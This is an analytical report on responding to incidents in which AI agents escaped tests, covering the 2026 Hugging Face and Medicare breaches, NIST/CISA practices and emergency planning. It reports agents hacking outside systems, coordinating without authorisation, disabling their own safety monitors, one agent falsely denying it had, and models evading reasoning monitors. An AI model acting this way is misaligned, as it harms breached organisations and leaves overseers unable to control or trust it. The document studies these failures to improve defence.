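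The two explanations require different repairs. If the configuration was the only problem, Anthropic could correct it and resume testing. If the models also tend to ignore signs that they are harming someone, the same thing could happen wherever they have access to real systems, and Anthropic would have to change how it trains them. A response plan should therefore treat the first explanation as provisional and name someone to revisit it. OpenAI's restart on July 7 shows what can happen when a company repairs only the first fault it finds.

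Anthropic also arranged an outside investigation by METR, which will run for eight weeks at first and can be extended if both agree. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. This wider access is valuable because Anthropic's first search did not find everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, shows that the company was still analysing the incidents a month after disclosing them.

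### The Medicare portal

The Australian case took longest to come to light. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

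Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days later.

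The breach therefore went undetected for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then waited at least 29 more before telling the victim. The second delay is harder to excuse, because during it OpenAI published its long report on Hugging Face while the agency responsible for Medicare did not know it had a flaw to repair. The five-day deadline in the EU's Code of Practice is a useful comparison, although it did not protect Australia.

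OpenAI may have needed time to separate real break-ins from failed attempts among so many records, but it could have sent a short warning first. Services Australia could then have checked its own logs and repaired the portal while OpenAI continued to investigate.

OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It sent its email at 2:42 a.m. Australian time to an address where the public reports security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia noticed it until a daily inbox check almost 36 hours later. Staff spent the next few days confirming the flaw. A phone call to a senior security official would probably have saved at least the first day and a half, and might have brought the matter to ministers sooner.

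OpenAI could also have contacted the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, which had published a notice about the Hugging Face incident on July 24 (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). When the notice came out, Australia did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its government systems five weeks earlier.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident had potentially affected three other government systems. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. The released messages also show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.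 A plan for notifying a victim should specify who will speak publicly and when, so the victim has time to protect itself and prepare answers.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen this

Researchers had discussed for years whether an AI system might escape a test. OpenAI had plainly considered it, since its test environment had controls against unauthorised network activity. The company also had two response plans before July, one for AI safety incidents and one for cybersecurity, which it described in its governance framework in May. The safety plan set out how staff should detect, assess, investigate and contain an incident, and consider whether to inform outsiders.

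OpenAI had plans, but they were weak at the point where a model's misbehaviour became a security problem. OpenAI concluded afterwards that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it may require several specialist teams. It then began to add what staff had needed on June 27, including triggers for misaligned behaviour and clear authority to pause work.

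Misconfiguration, one of the most common faults in computing, affected both companies. The news agency AAP reported that a mistake by Irregular, a company that provides test environments, had also let OpenAI's agents connect to the internet. Anthropic found its own cases in old transcripts, which suggests that nobody had prepared for the possibility that a supposed simulation was real. An inexpensive precaution would be to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before every test, and to cancel the test if the attempt succeeded.

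Sometimes the testers turned on internet access deliberately. The UK's AI Security Institute did this in evaluations of both companies' models to make conditions closer to those of a real attacker. OpenAI described the resulting incident in August as a reason for the industry to develop better standards for test environments. Harm to outsiders is foreseeable when an agent that is trying to hack something has internet access. The testers need a list of systems the agent may touch, someone watching who can stop it, and a way for outsiders to reach that person.

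The cooperation among agents at OpenAI was less predictable. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. But limiting the damage did not require foreseeing the cooperation, because stopping every run of the evaluation on June 27 would have interrupted the agents whatever they were doing.

OpenAI's own framework might also have required more protection during the tests. In July one critic told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's specific questions about this, and the threshold's wording leaves room for dispute. If a company has to run a dangerous test to find out whether a model is dangerous, it should treat the model as dangerous until the test is over.

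### From one announcement to a series of reports

At first, whether the public heard about an incident depended on how OpenAI classified it. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face incident as an ordinary security incident because it had affected the security of other organisations. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* explains that OpenAI did not disclose an earlier episode, in which agents had used a German wiki without permission, because it considered the episode a case of misalignment. The wiki's administrator had to delete pages that the agents had created.

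The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that such an episode does not fit the categories in the EU's Code of Practice either. The incident caused no security breach and no measurable harm. It was still a valuable warning, because it showed agents using outside services in ways nobody had approved. It would probably count as a control incident under the US agencies' October guidance.

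OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework on September 16. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI said at the time that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer.

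By October 16 the series had reached 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

Fifteen US states demanded that evidence about Hugging Face be preserved, The Next Web reports, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating. The European Commission was also planning to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic.

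### When agents weaken their own monitoring

On October 20 OpenAI disclosed two incidents from its internal coding work that pose a harder problem for response planning. On October 3 an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Its instructions had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026), the source for these details, adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

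OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for the agents' behavior. They may have followed their instructions too eagerly, or they may have some tendency to avoid being watched. Clearer instructions might be enough in the first case, but in the second an agent could look for another way around them. Until OpenAI knows which is true, it needs protections that work in both cases. The simplest is to deny agents the permissions needed to change their monitors.

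OpenAI did not rate the two incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). That is reasonable if severity means damage done. But companies rely on monitors to discover other damage, so losing one should trigger an urgent response even when nothing else has gone wrong.

Suppose agents misbehave seriously in 1,000 runs a year and a monitor catches 95% of these, missing 50. If the agents also switch off the monitor in 50 of the 1,000 runs, the company misses all of those and about 48 of the other 950. Undetected failures nearly double, to about 98, although the monitor is as accurate as before. Tests of its accuracy would not reveal the problem, because they measure how well it works when it is on.

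The company can make up for most of this loss with a second system, beyond the agent's reach, that receives a regular signal from every monitor and stops the agent if a signal ends. OpenAI's Control Room, its central switch for stopping research models, follows the same principle. Staff should also check an agent's account of its actions against logs that the agent cannot edit, since the Astra agent's denial was false.

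A monitor can be wrong even when it stays on. Many of OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes while it works. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra and similar models could evade these monitors in adversarial tests, mostly when testers had told them to try. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. noze reports that in one of Anthropic's cases, the model's own reasoning persuaded a monitor. A plan is safer if at least one of its triggers depends only on the model's actions, such as connecting to an unapproved address, and not on what the model writes.

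### Whether the response worked

There is a good case that the companies did more than protect their reputations. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident the day after it understood what had happened. Anthropic then searched its own records and found cases that might otherwise have stayed hidden. OpenAI searched billions of runs, told Australia about a breach that Australia had not noticed, and began to publish incidents regularly. A company concerned only with its reputation could have stopped after investigating the Hugging Face incident.

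The same facts also show how badly detection had failed. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its own systems, but Anthropic and OpenAI found the other break-ins only by looking back. On July 28 OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by its other models or agents, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). Within about two weeks, its staff had recorded the Medicare breach. The July statement may have accurately described what OpenAI knew, but it would have been less misleading if OpenAI had also said how much of the search remained.

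The companies were much better at handling incidents than at noticing them. A retrospective search can help a victim fix a vulnerability, but only after an agent has exploited it. Later cases suggest that detection has improved. On September 20, OpenAI's monitoring took 15 minutes to detect the agent that reached an outside chatbot. The company published the two October monitoring cases 14 and 17 days after they occurred, whereas 83 days passed between the Medicare breach and the email to Services Australia.

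This improvement is real for the incidents OpenAI has found, but nobody can count the incidents it has missed. The number of published cases is a poor measure of progress because it rises both when agents misbehave more and when staff search harder. Companies could provide better evidence by reporting whether they discovered each incident through a live alert, a later search or an outside complaint. If the share found through live alerts rose over several years, outsiders would have reason to believe that detection was improving.

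### What the incidents imply for released models

The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's four incidents happened during hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, which is not how ordinary customers use the models. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated the hacking evaluation with the standard instructions and software of Codex, its coding product. The models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs OpenAI checked.

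That is a large reduction, but released models do far more work than models under test. If an agent went out of bounds in one test run in 100, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 10,000. A million similar runs a day would still produce 100 incidents daily. The true number is probably much lower, because few customers give their agents hacking tasks. However, OpenAI only recommends the reviewing model to customers, so some may run agents without it.

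The Medicare breach is more worrying in this respect. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, but its task was to research medical spending, which a customer might well request. The October cases are closer still to everyday use, since they occurred during routine programming and one involved GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has released. A business that uses agents should therefore plan for the possibility that one will enter someone else's system or switch off a safeguard. Unlike OpenAI, it probably can't search billions of runs afterwards, but it can keep logs of what its agents do, limit the systems they can reach, and decide in advance who will call the owner if an agent enters an outside system.

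Tests run without safeguards are most relevant to models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Someone who stole a model's parameters, or downloaded an open-weight model of similar ability, could run it much as OpenAI did in July, but without the security staff who eventually stopped it.

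## Emergency plans shared by companies and governments

An incident becomes an emergency when one organisation can no longer contain it, or when others must act to limit serious harm. The pharmacy in the earlier example could stop its assistant from cancelling prescriptions by switching it off, so its own plan was enough. However, a developer cannot switch off a stolen copy of its model. If someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer could close that person's account within minutes, but hospitals, laboratories and the companies that make DNA to order would have to deal with the pathogen.

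The Medicare breach met the second condition on a small scale. OpenAI could stop its agent, but only Services Australia could repair the portal.

Much of the work in a larger emergency would also fall to people outside the AI industry. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, lists among its research priorities faster repair of flaws in critical infrastructure, worldwide screening of DNA orders and shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyberattacks.

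### The ten practices of October 2026

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. That summer, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had said that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reported that many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

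| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build the organisation's and its staff's readiness to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Limit the damage and stop the unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before agents resume work. |
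| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

The agencies define a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These are the explicit or implicit rules and barriers that define the agents' task or keep people in charge of it. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

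A cybersecurity incident targets an information system, whereas a control incident is one in which the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But an agent can also cause a control incident without breaching any computer's security, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine without approval. A company that sends only security breaches to its response team could miss such a case.

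The definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed. Suppose a company's agent sends $50,000 to an unknown account. This is an attack if the agent obeyed instructions that a criminal had hidden in an invoice, and a control incident if the agent decided on the payment without any instruction. Staff may need days to find out which it was, but they have to freeze the payment and stop the agent either way, so they should do both without waiting to find out.

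The announcement by NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly than the practices do, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Under the practices' definition, an incident need not affect anyone outside the company. If an agent switched off its own monitor, as OpenAI's did in October, a company using the announcement's description might decide that nothing reportable had happened.

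### Preparing people as well as machines

The technical controls limit agents to the access they need and keep them on isolated, closely monitored machines that staff can stop quickly, because agents are expected to often find and exploit any mistake in the setup.

For the staff, the agencies recommend clear criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. Severity depends on factors such as what the agents did and how much they affected internal or external systems, and some of the practices may apply only to more serious incidents. The agencies leave a common method of scoring to future work, so each company has to devise its own. A hypothetical developer might use this scale:

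| Level | Example | Who must know | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: near-miss | An agent finds an open route to the internet but does not use it. | The team running the test, the same day | Close the route before the next run. |
| 1: internal | An agent uses the internet without permission but enters nobody's system. | The head of security, within an hour | Stop the run. |
| 2: external | An agent enters another organisation's system. | The chief executive and the victim, by phone, the same day | Stop every run of the test. |
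| 3: emergency | The developer cannot account for every copy of the model, or outsiders must act to prevent serious harm. | The government, at once | Stop the model everywhere the developer controls it. |

Staff should score an incident by the worst outcome they cannot yet rule out, then lower the score as they learn more. Cruise did the reverse when it classified its collision as minor after 20 minutes.

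The agencies also recommend channels for outsiders to report control incidents. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had broken in, but not whose it was. A victim in that position would have to contact every large developer separately and hope that someone at each could match the report to a running test. Each developer therefore needs someone available at all hours, including at night, who can check reports against a list of current tests. A shared address that forwards each report to all developers would save the victim the most time.

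Outside auditors can check these arrangements before an incident, and the agencies encourage companies to work with independent ones. CyberScoop reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and question why the companies do not use established incident response firms. A serious incident probably needs both kinds of expertise, because incident response firms know how to trace an intruder and preserve evidence, while METR's staff know more about how models behave.

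### Detection, shutdown and evidence

The agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to do almost exactly that because there was too much data for people to read. No staff could read billions of runs, but if triggers based only on agents' actions handle the clear cases, people can concentrate on the alerts that need judgement.

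Companies should also have shutdown policies that determine when to take a model or test offline. The agencies want senior executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the relevant risks. This is sensible for restarts, because an executive can weigh the delay against a danger that the project's own team may want to play down. But waiting for an executive could delay a pause by hours if the executive is on a plane. A company can avoid this problem by letting duty staff pause any test on their own and requiring an executive's approval only to resume it.

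Before approving a restart, the executive should know how the agent got out, whether staff have closed that route, and whether anyone has looked for others. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, it had closed the known route but had not searched enough for others. If a separate team had spent a day trying to escape from the repaired environment, it might have found the remaining way out.

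Investigators need the logs of each agent's instructions and actions, as well as any messages the agents exchanged. In an emergency that involves several organisations, each may hold only part of the evidence, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did. Companies should agree beforehand on terms for exchanging evidence, because negotiating a confidentiality agreement during the emergency could delay the investigation by days.

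### Whom to tell

The agencies list affected parties first, then the government, then the public. This is a reasonable order of urgency when a victim still has a flaw to repair. The first call can cover just which system the agent entered, when, which passwords it obtained and whom to call back. With the same information, a government can warn other organisations that use the same software. A public account can usually wait until the victim has repaired the flaw, because publishing earlier may help criminals find it.

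If the victim cannot protect itself or the danger is spreading, the company should tell all three at about the same time. For example, a company whose agents were interfering with a water supply should warn residents without waiting to finish a private report for the utility.

The practices are voluntary, so a company can legally ignore them, but laws in California and the EU still set reporting deadlines for the incidents they cover.

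### What NIST's workshop left to do

The October practices concern agents that get out of control, mostly in training and evaluation. On November 2, NIST published a broader report, IR 8621, on the May 14 workshop, where more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere discussed attacks on AI systems, misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The published agenda lists a panel on who should do what in incidents involving AI agents. One panellist came from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into two months later.

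The report examines gaps in preparedness, and NIST's plans indicate where participants saw them. NIST intends to update its incident response guidelines, including SP 800-61, and explore new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. It also proposes work on monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing, and on clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

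Unclear responsibilities can leave a failure unreported even when many people know about it. Suppose a model update causes the AI assistants at 50 pharmacies to cancel prescriptions. Each pharmacy hears from a few customers and assumes that the developer already knows. The developer sees only normal traffic, because the cancellations happen in the pharmacies' own systems. If contracts required each pharmacy to report any unexplained change in its assistant's actions, the developer could learn of the problem from any of the 50.

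The work follows from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In their workshop presentation, Raunak and Cihon quote the plan's instruction to include AI in response teams' standards and technical capabilities, such as "fly-away kits", the portable equipment a team takes to the scene. A team called to a hospital with a malfunctioning AI system would need tools and training to examine the model's records as well as the hospital's servers, and a contact it could reach at the developer.

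### No shared threshold for an emergency

Even a well-equipped emergency team can't respond to an AI incident until someone alerts it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for the research organisation RAND in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They define loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They found that the industry's safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating risks, and that there were no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

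Governments and companies also did not agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best. Somani and colleagues point out that early warning depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, which outsiders seldom check. If a developer misses the signs or underestimates them, officials may not learn of the danger until it has spread.

A hypothetical case shows the danger of having no common threshold. An agent has copied itself to ten rented computers, and the number of copies doubles every six hours. One developer plans to call the government as soon as it learns that any copy is outside its control. It calls after six hours, when there are 20 copies, and the cloud companies that own the computers can probably find them all in an afternoon. Another developer plans to wait for confirmed damage, so it calls after 48 hours, when there are 2,560 copies.

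Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They consider firewalls and other ordinary security tools essential but possibly insufficient.

A low threshold produces false alarms. If developers made 50 emergency calls a year and only one was serious, officials might respond slowly to that one. A two-stage threshold reduces this problem. At the first stage, the developer tells a duty officer that it cannot yet explain what its agents have done, and the officer checks that the right people are available. A false alarm at this stage takes a few people an hour. The government begins an emergency response only at the second stage, when the developer cannot account for every copy of a model or needs outsiders to act.

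Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it, and escalation procedures that developers rehearse regularly. They also want governments to consider mandatory reporting and to provide protected channels for developers' employees to raise concerns. Those employees may be the only people outside senior management who know that a company has crossed a threshold without notifying anyone.

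The RAND study dates from July 2025, before the incidents of the following summer. Those incidents were much less severe than the study's worst cases, because the companies could still stop their agents once they decided to. But the gap the study identified remains. Under the October practices, each company sets its own criteria, so two developers can still reach opposite conclusions about the same event.

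### China's four phases

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, meaning events that could kill or injure dozens of people or cause billions of dollars of damage.

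China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases. Authorities first prevent and prepare for emergencies, then watch for them and issue warnings, then respond and rescue people, and finally rebuild. In September 2025, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services. Providers are to prepare before an emergency, monitor continuously, act quickly and assess their own response afterwards. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including model tampering and AI-generated cyberattacks, and into four levels of severity. They also recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

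US agencies have not yet produced a common severity scale. China has an established system for assigning responsibilities and mobilising resources, which it has used in natural disasters and epidemics. Officials who already know how to evacuate a district or run emergency hospitals do not need a new procedure for doing so when an AI system causes the emergency.

The plans are less developed where AI differs from other hazards. Zhang and colleagues note that China's AI rules mostly address harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. They suggest that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The frameworks' thresholds for dangerous capabilities would serve as preparation, and regular tests would provide early warning.

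This proposal covers the first two phases of an emergency. Zhang and colleagues compare their focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Many American companies' frameworks have a similar focus. They specify in detail when a model needs stronger safeguards but cover little of what happens after those safeguards fail. A country that combined such frameworks with China's emergency system would still need a rule for when the government should treat a company's warning as an emergency.

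### What companies and agencies have rehearsed

CISA held its first tabletop exercise on AI incidents in 2024, in which participants talked through a fictional event. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry took part at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, according to SecurityWeek. Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises*, a participant's account, lists OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the FBI and the NSA among the organisations involved.

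A second exercise tested a draft playbook for cooperation between companies and government. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that participants included both AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. The exercise was useful because the people who would have to follow the playbook could find its faults while it was still a draft. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon took their working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident from the playbook.

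That definition also shows that the exercises were likely to miss threats from an AI system to someone else's systems. The first exercise concerned incidents that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, the systems it enables or creates, or the information on them. The 2026 incident fell outside this definition because OpenAI's agents threatened Hugging Face's servers, which the agents had neither enabled nor created.

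OpenAI's participation in 2024 therefore did not prepare its on-call staff for the alert of June 27, 2026, but it would be unfair to conclude that the exercise failed. In CISA's press release on the first exercise, a representative of Microsoft, the host, praised simulations for encouraging learning and sharing. That is plausible, but it is an opinion given on the day and does not show whether anyone later responded faster.

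Axios reported in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had held their own tabletop exercises on political and public backlash. The companies have reason to prepare for public anger, but such exercises do not test whether an engineer can find every running copy of a model or whether a victim will answer the phone.

Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer who advises companies on data and cybersecurity, writes in *Thought for the week* that many of them have well-developed crisis plans, tested in exercises and real attacks, but that not many have updated those plans for AI incidents.

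Commentators on government cybersecurity have also questioned how much anyone can learn from documents. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) argues that a completed assessment cannot show whether defences and response procedures will work together, and proposes shared criteria for exercises. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, calls for realistic, military-style exercises that expose blind spots before an attack. Both are opinion pieces, but a simple example supports them. An official in a discussion can say "we would email the agency" without anyone testing it, whereas in a live drill someone sends the email at 2:42 a.m. and records how long it takes to get an answer. Such a drill would have cost Services Australia almost nothing, and could have revealed the weakness that later left OpenAI's warning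 unread for almost 36 hours.

### Microsoft's proposals for when safeguards fail

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that governments separate three activities. Companies would have to report defined critical incidents, would work with governments to contain and repair them, and would have legal protection when they shared vulnerabilities, near-misses and warning signs.

The Frontier Model Forum, to which Microsoft belongs, drew a similar distinction between reporting and response at the May workshop. Companies send reports to an authority after an incident, while a response happens in real time and requires two-way communication. The Forum warned against information-sharing schemes that unintentionally trigger reporting duties. If an engineer's urgent call to a competitor could count as a formal notification, the company's lawyers would want to approve it first.

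American aviation has long protected near-miss reports. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially through a programme run by NASA, which cannot suspend their licences and removes their names before sharing the lessons. An AI company would take less risk by describing a near-miss to a similar body than by publishing it. The protection should not extend to actual harm, or companies could use it to hide incidents that victims need to know about.

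Microsoft also wants governments to set up a coordinated way to receive reports, secure channels, joint response procedures, recovery plans, exercises for severe incidents and reviews afterwards. For incidents that cross borders, it proposes national points of contact, common fields for incident information and joint exercises. A national contact would have helped in the Medicare case, because OpenAI could have reached a responsible official without knowing which agency ran the portal.

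A further proposal would give systems with serious consequences a "safety brake", under outside control, that could pause, isolate or end unauthorised activity. Another would use legislation to authorise governments in advance to take graduated measures, from demanding more information to restricting access to computing power. Officials who lack this authority when an emergency begins can only ask a company to cooperate. But an attacker who took control of a safety brake could shut down a hospital's systems, so the brake needs at least as much protection as the model it stops.

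Microsoft sells both AI systems and the computing power to run them, and it would help shape the rules it proposes. Large companies can also afford reporting staff and regular exercises more easily than smaller competitors. These interests are a reason to examine the details of the proposal, but they don't make a list of phone numbers or a joint drill less useful.

### Whether anyone can plan for the unforeseen

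Companies and governments mostly cannot write detailed instructions for emergencies they haven't foreseen. A procedure for stolen passwords, for example, doesn't help if AI agents are leaving messages for one another on a public wiki. General capacity is more likely to carry over from one emergency to another. It includes people with the authority to act, contacts who answer, spare staff and equipment, and practice in making decisions together.

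In 2001, New York City's emergency managers had prepared a pier on the Hudson River for an exercise on September 12, in which they would practise distributing medicine after a biological attack. On September 11 they lost their command centre at the World Trade Center, and within days they were running the response from the pier. The script for the exercise was useless, but the space, equipment and working relationships helped them respond.

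Britain's pandemic planning shows the limits of preparation. In 2016 the government rehearsed its response to severe influenza in Exercise Cygnus, which found that the country's plans and capacity would not be enough. The government had not acted on many of the lessons when Covid-19 arrived. In 2024 the public inquiry into the pandemic concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country's stock of influenza drugs did not work against a coronavirus, while a large general capacity for testing and tracing infections would have helped against either disease.

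Two well-known cases are weak evidence, because people remember the exercises that proved relevant and forget the others. They do suggest that an exercise has two separate benefits: building capacity, as in New York, and finding weaknesses, as in Britain. Finding weaknesses is worth little unless someone has the money and the duty to correct them. An organisation should therefore record each weakness with an owner and a deadline, and check at the next exercise whether the owner has fixed it.

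General capacity can also be weaker than it looks. If an emergency call has to pass through six people, from an engineer at the developer to a minister, and each is reachable 90% of the time, the whole chain works only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If each person has a deputy who is equally reachable, and their absences are independent, the figure rises to about 94%. But people and their deputies are often away at the same time, such as on public holidays, so the true figure is lower. An organisation can measure it without predicting the next emergency, by calling the whole chain unannounced a few times a year.

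To test judgement as well as contacts, the organisers can write a scenario that the plan does not cover, without showing it to the participants beforehand. It might begin with a routine alert from a hacking test, like the one OpenAI's staff saw on June 27, followed by a call from an unfamiliar company reporting an intruder in its servers. The organisers can then record how long the participants take to connect the two events, and whether anyone stops the hacking test before then.

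No exercise can make people fast enough to stop a failure like Knight Capital's. Such failures require automatic responses, which can include limits on how much a system can spend or how many outside computers it can contact per minute. Engineers can set these limits without knowing why a system might exceed them.
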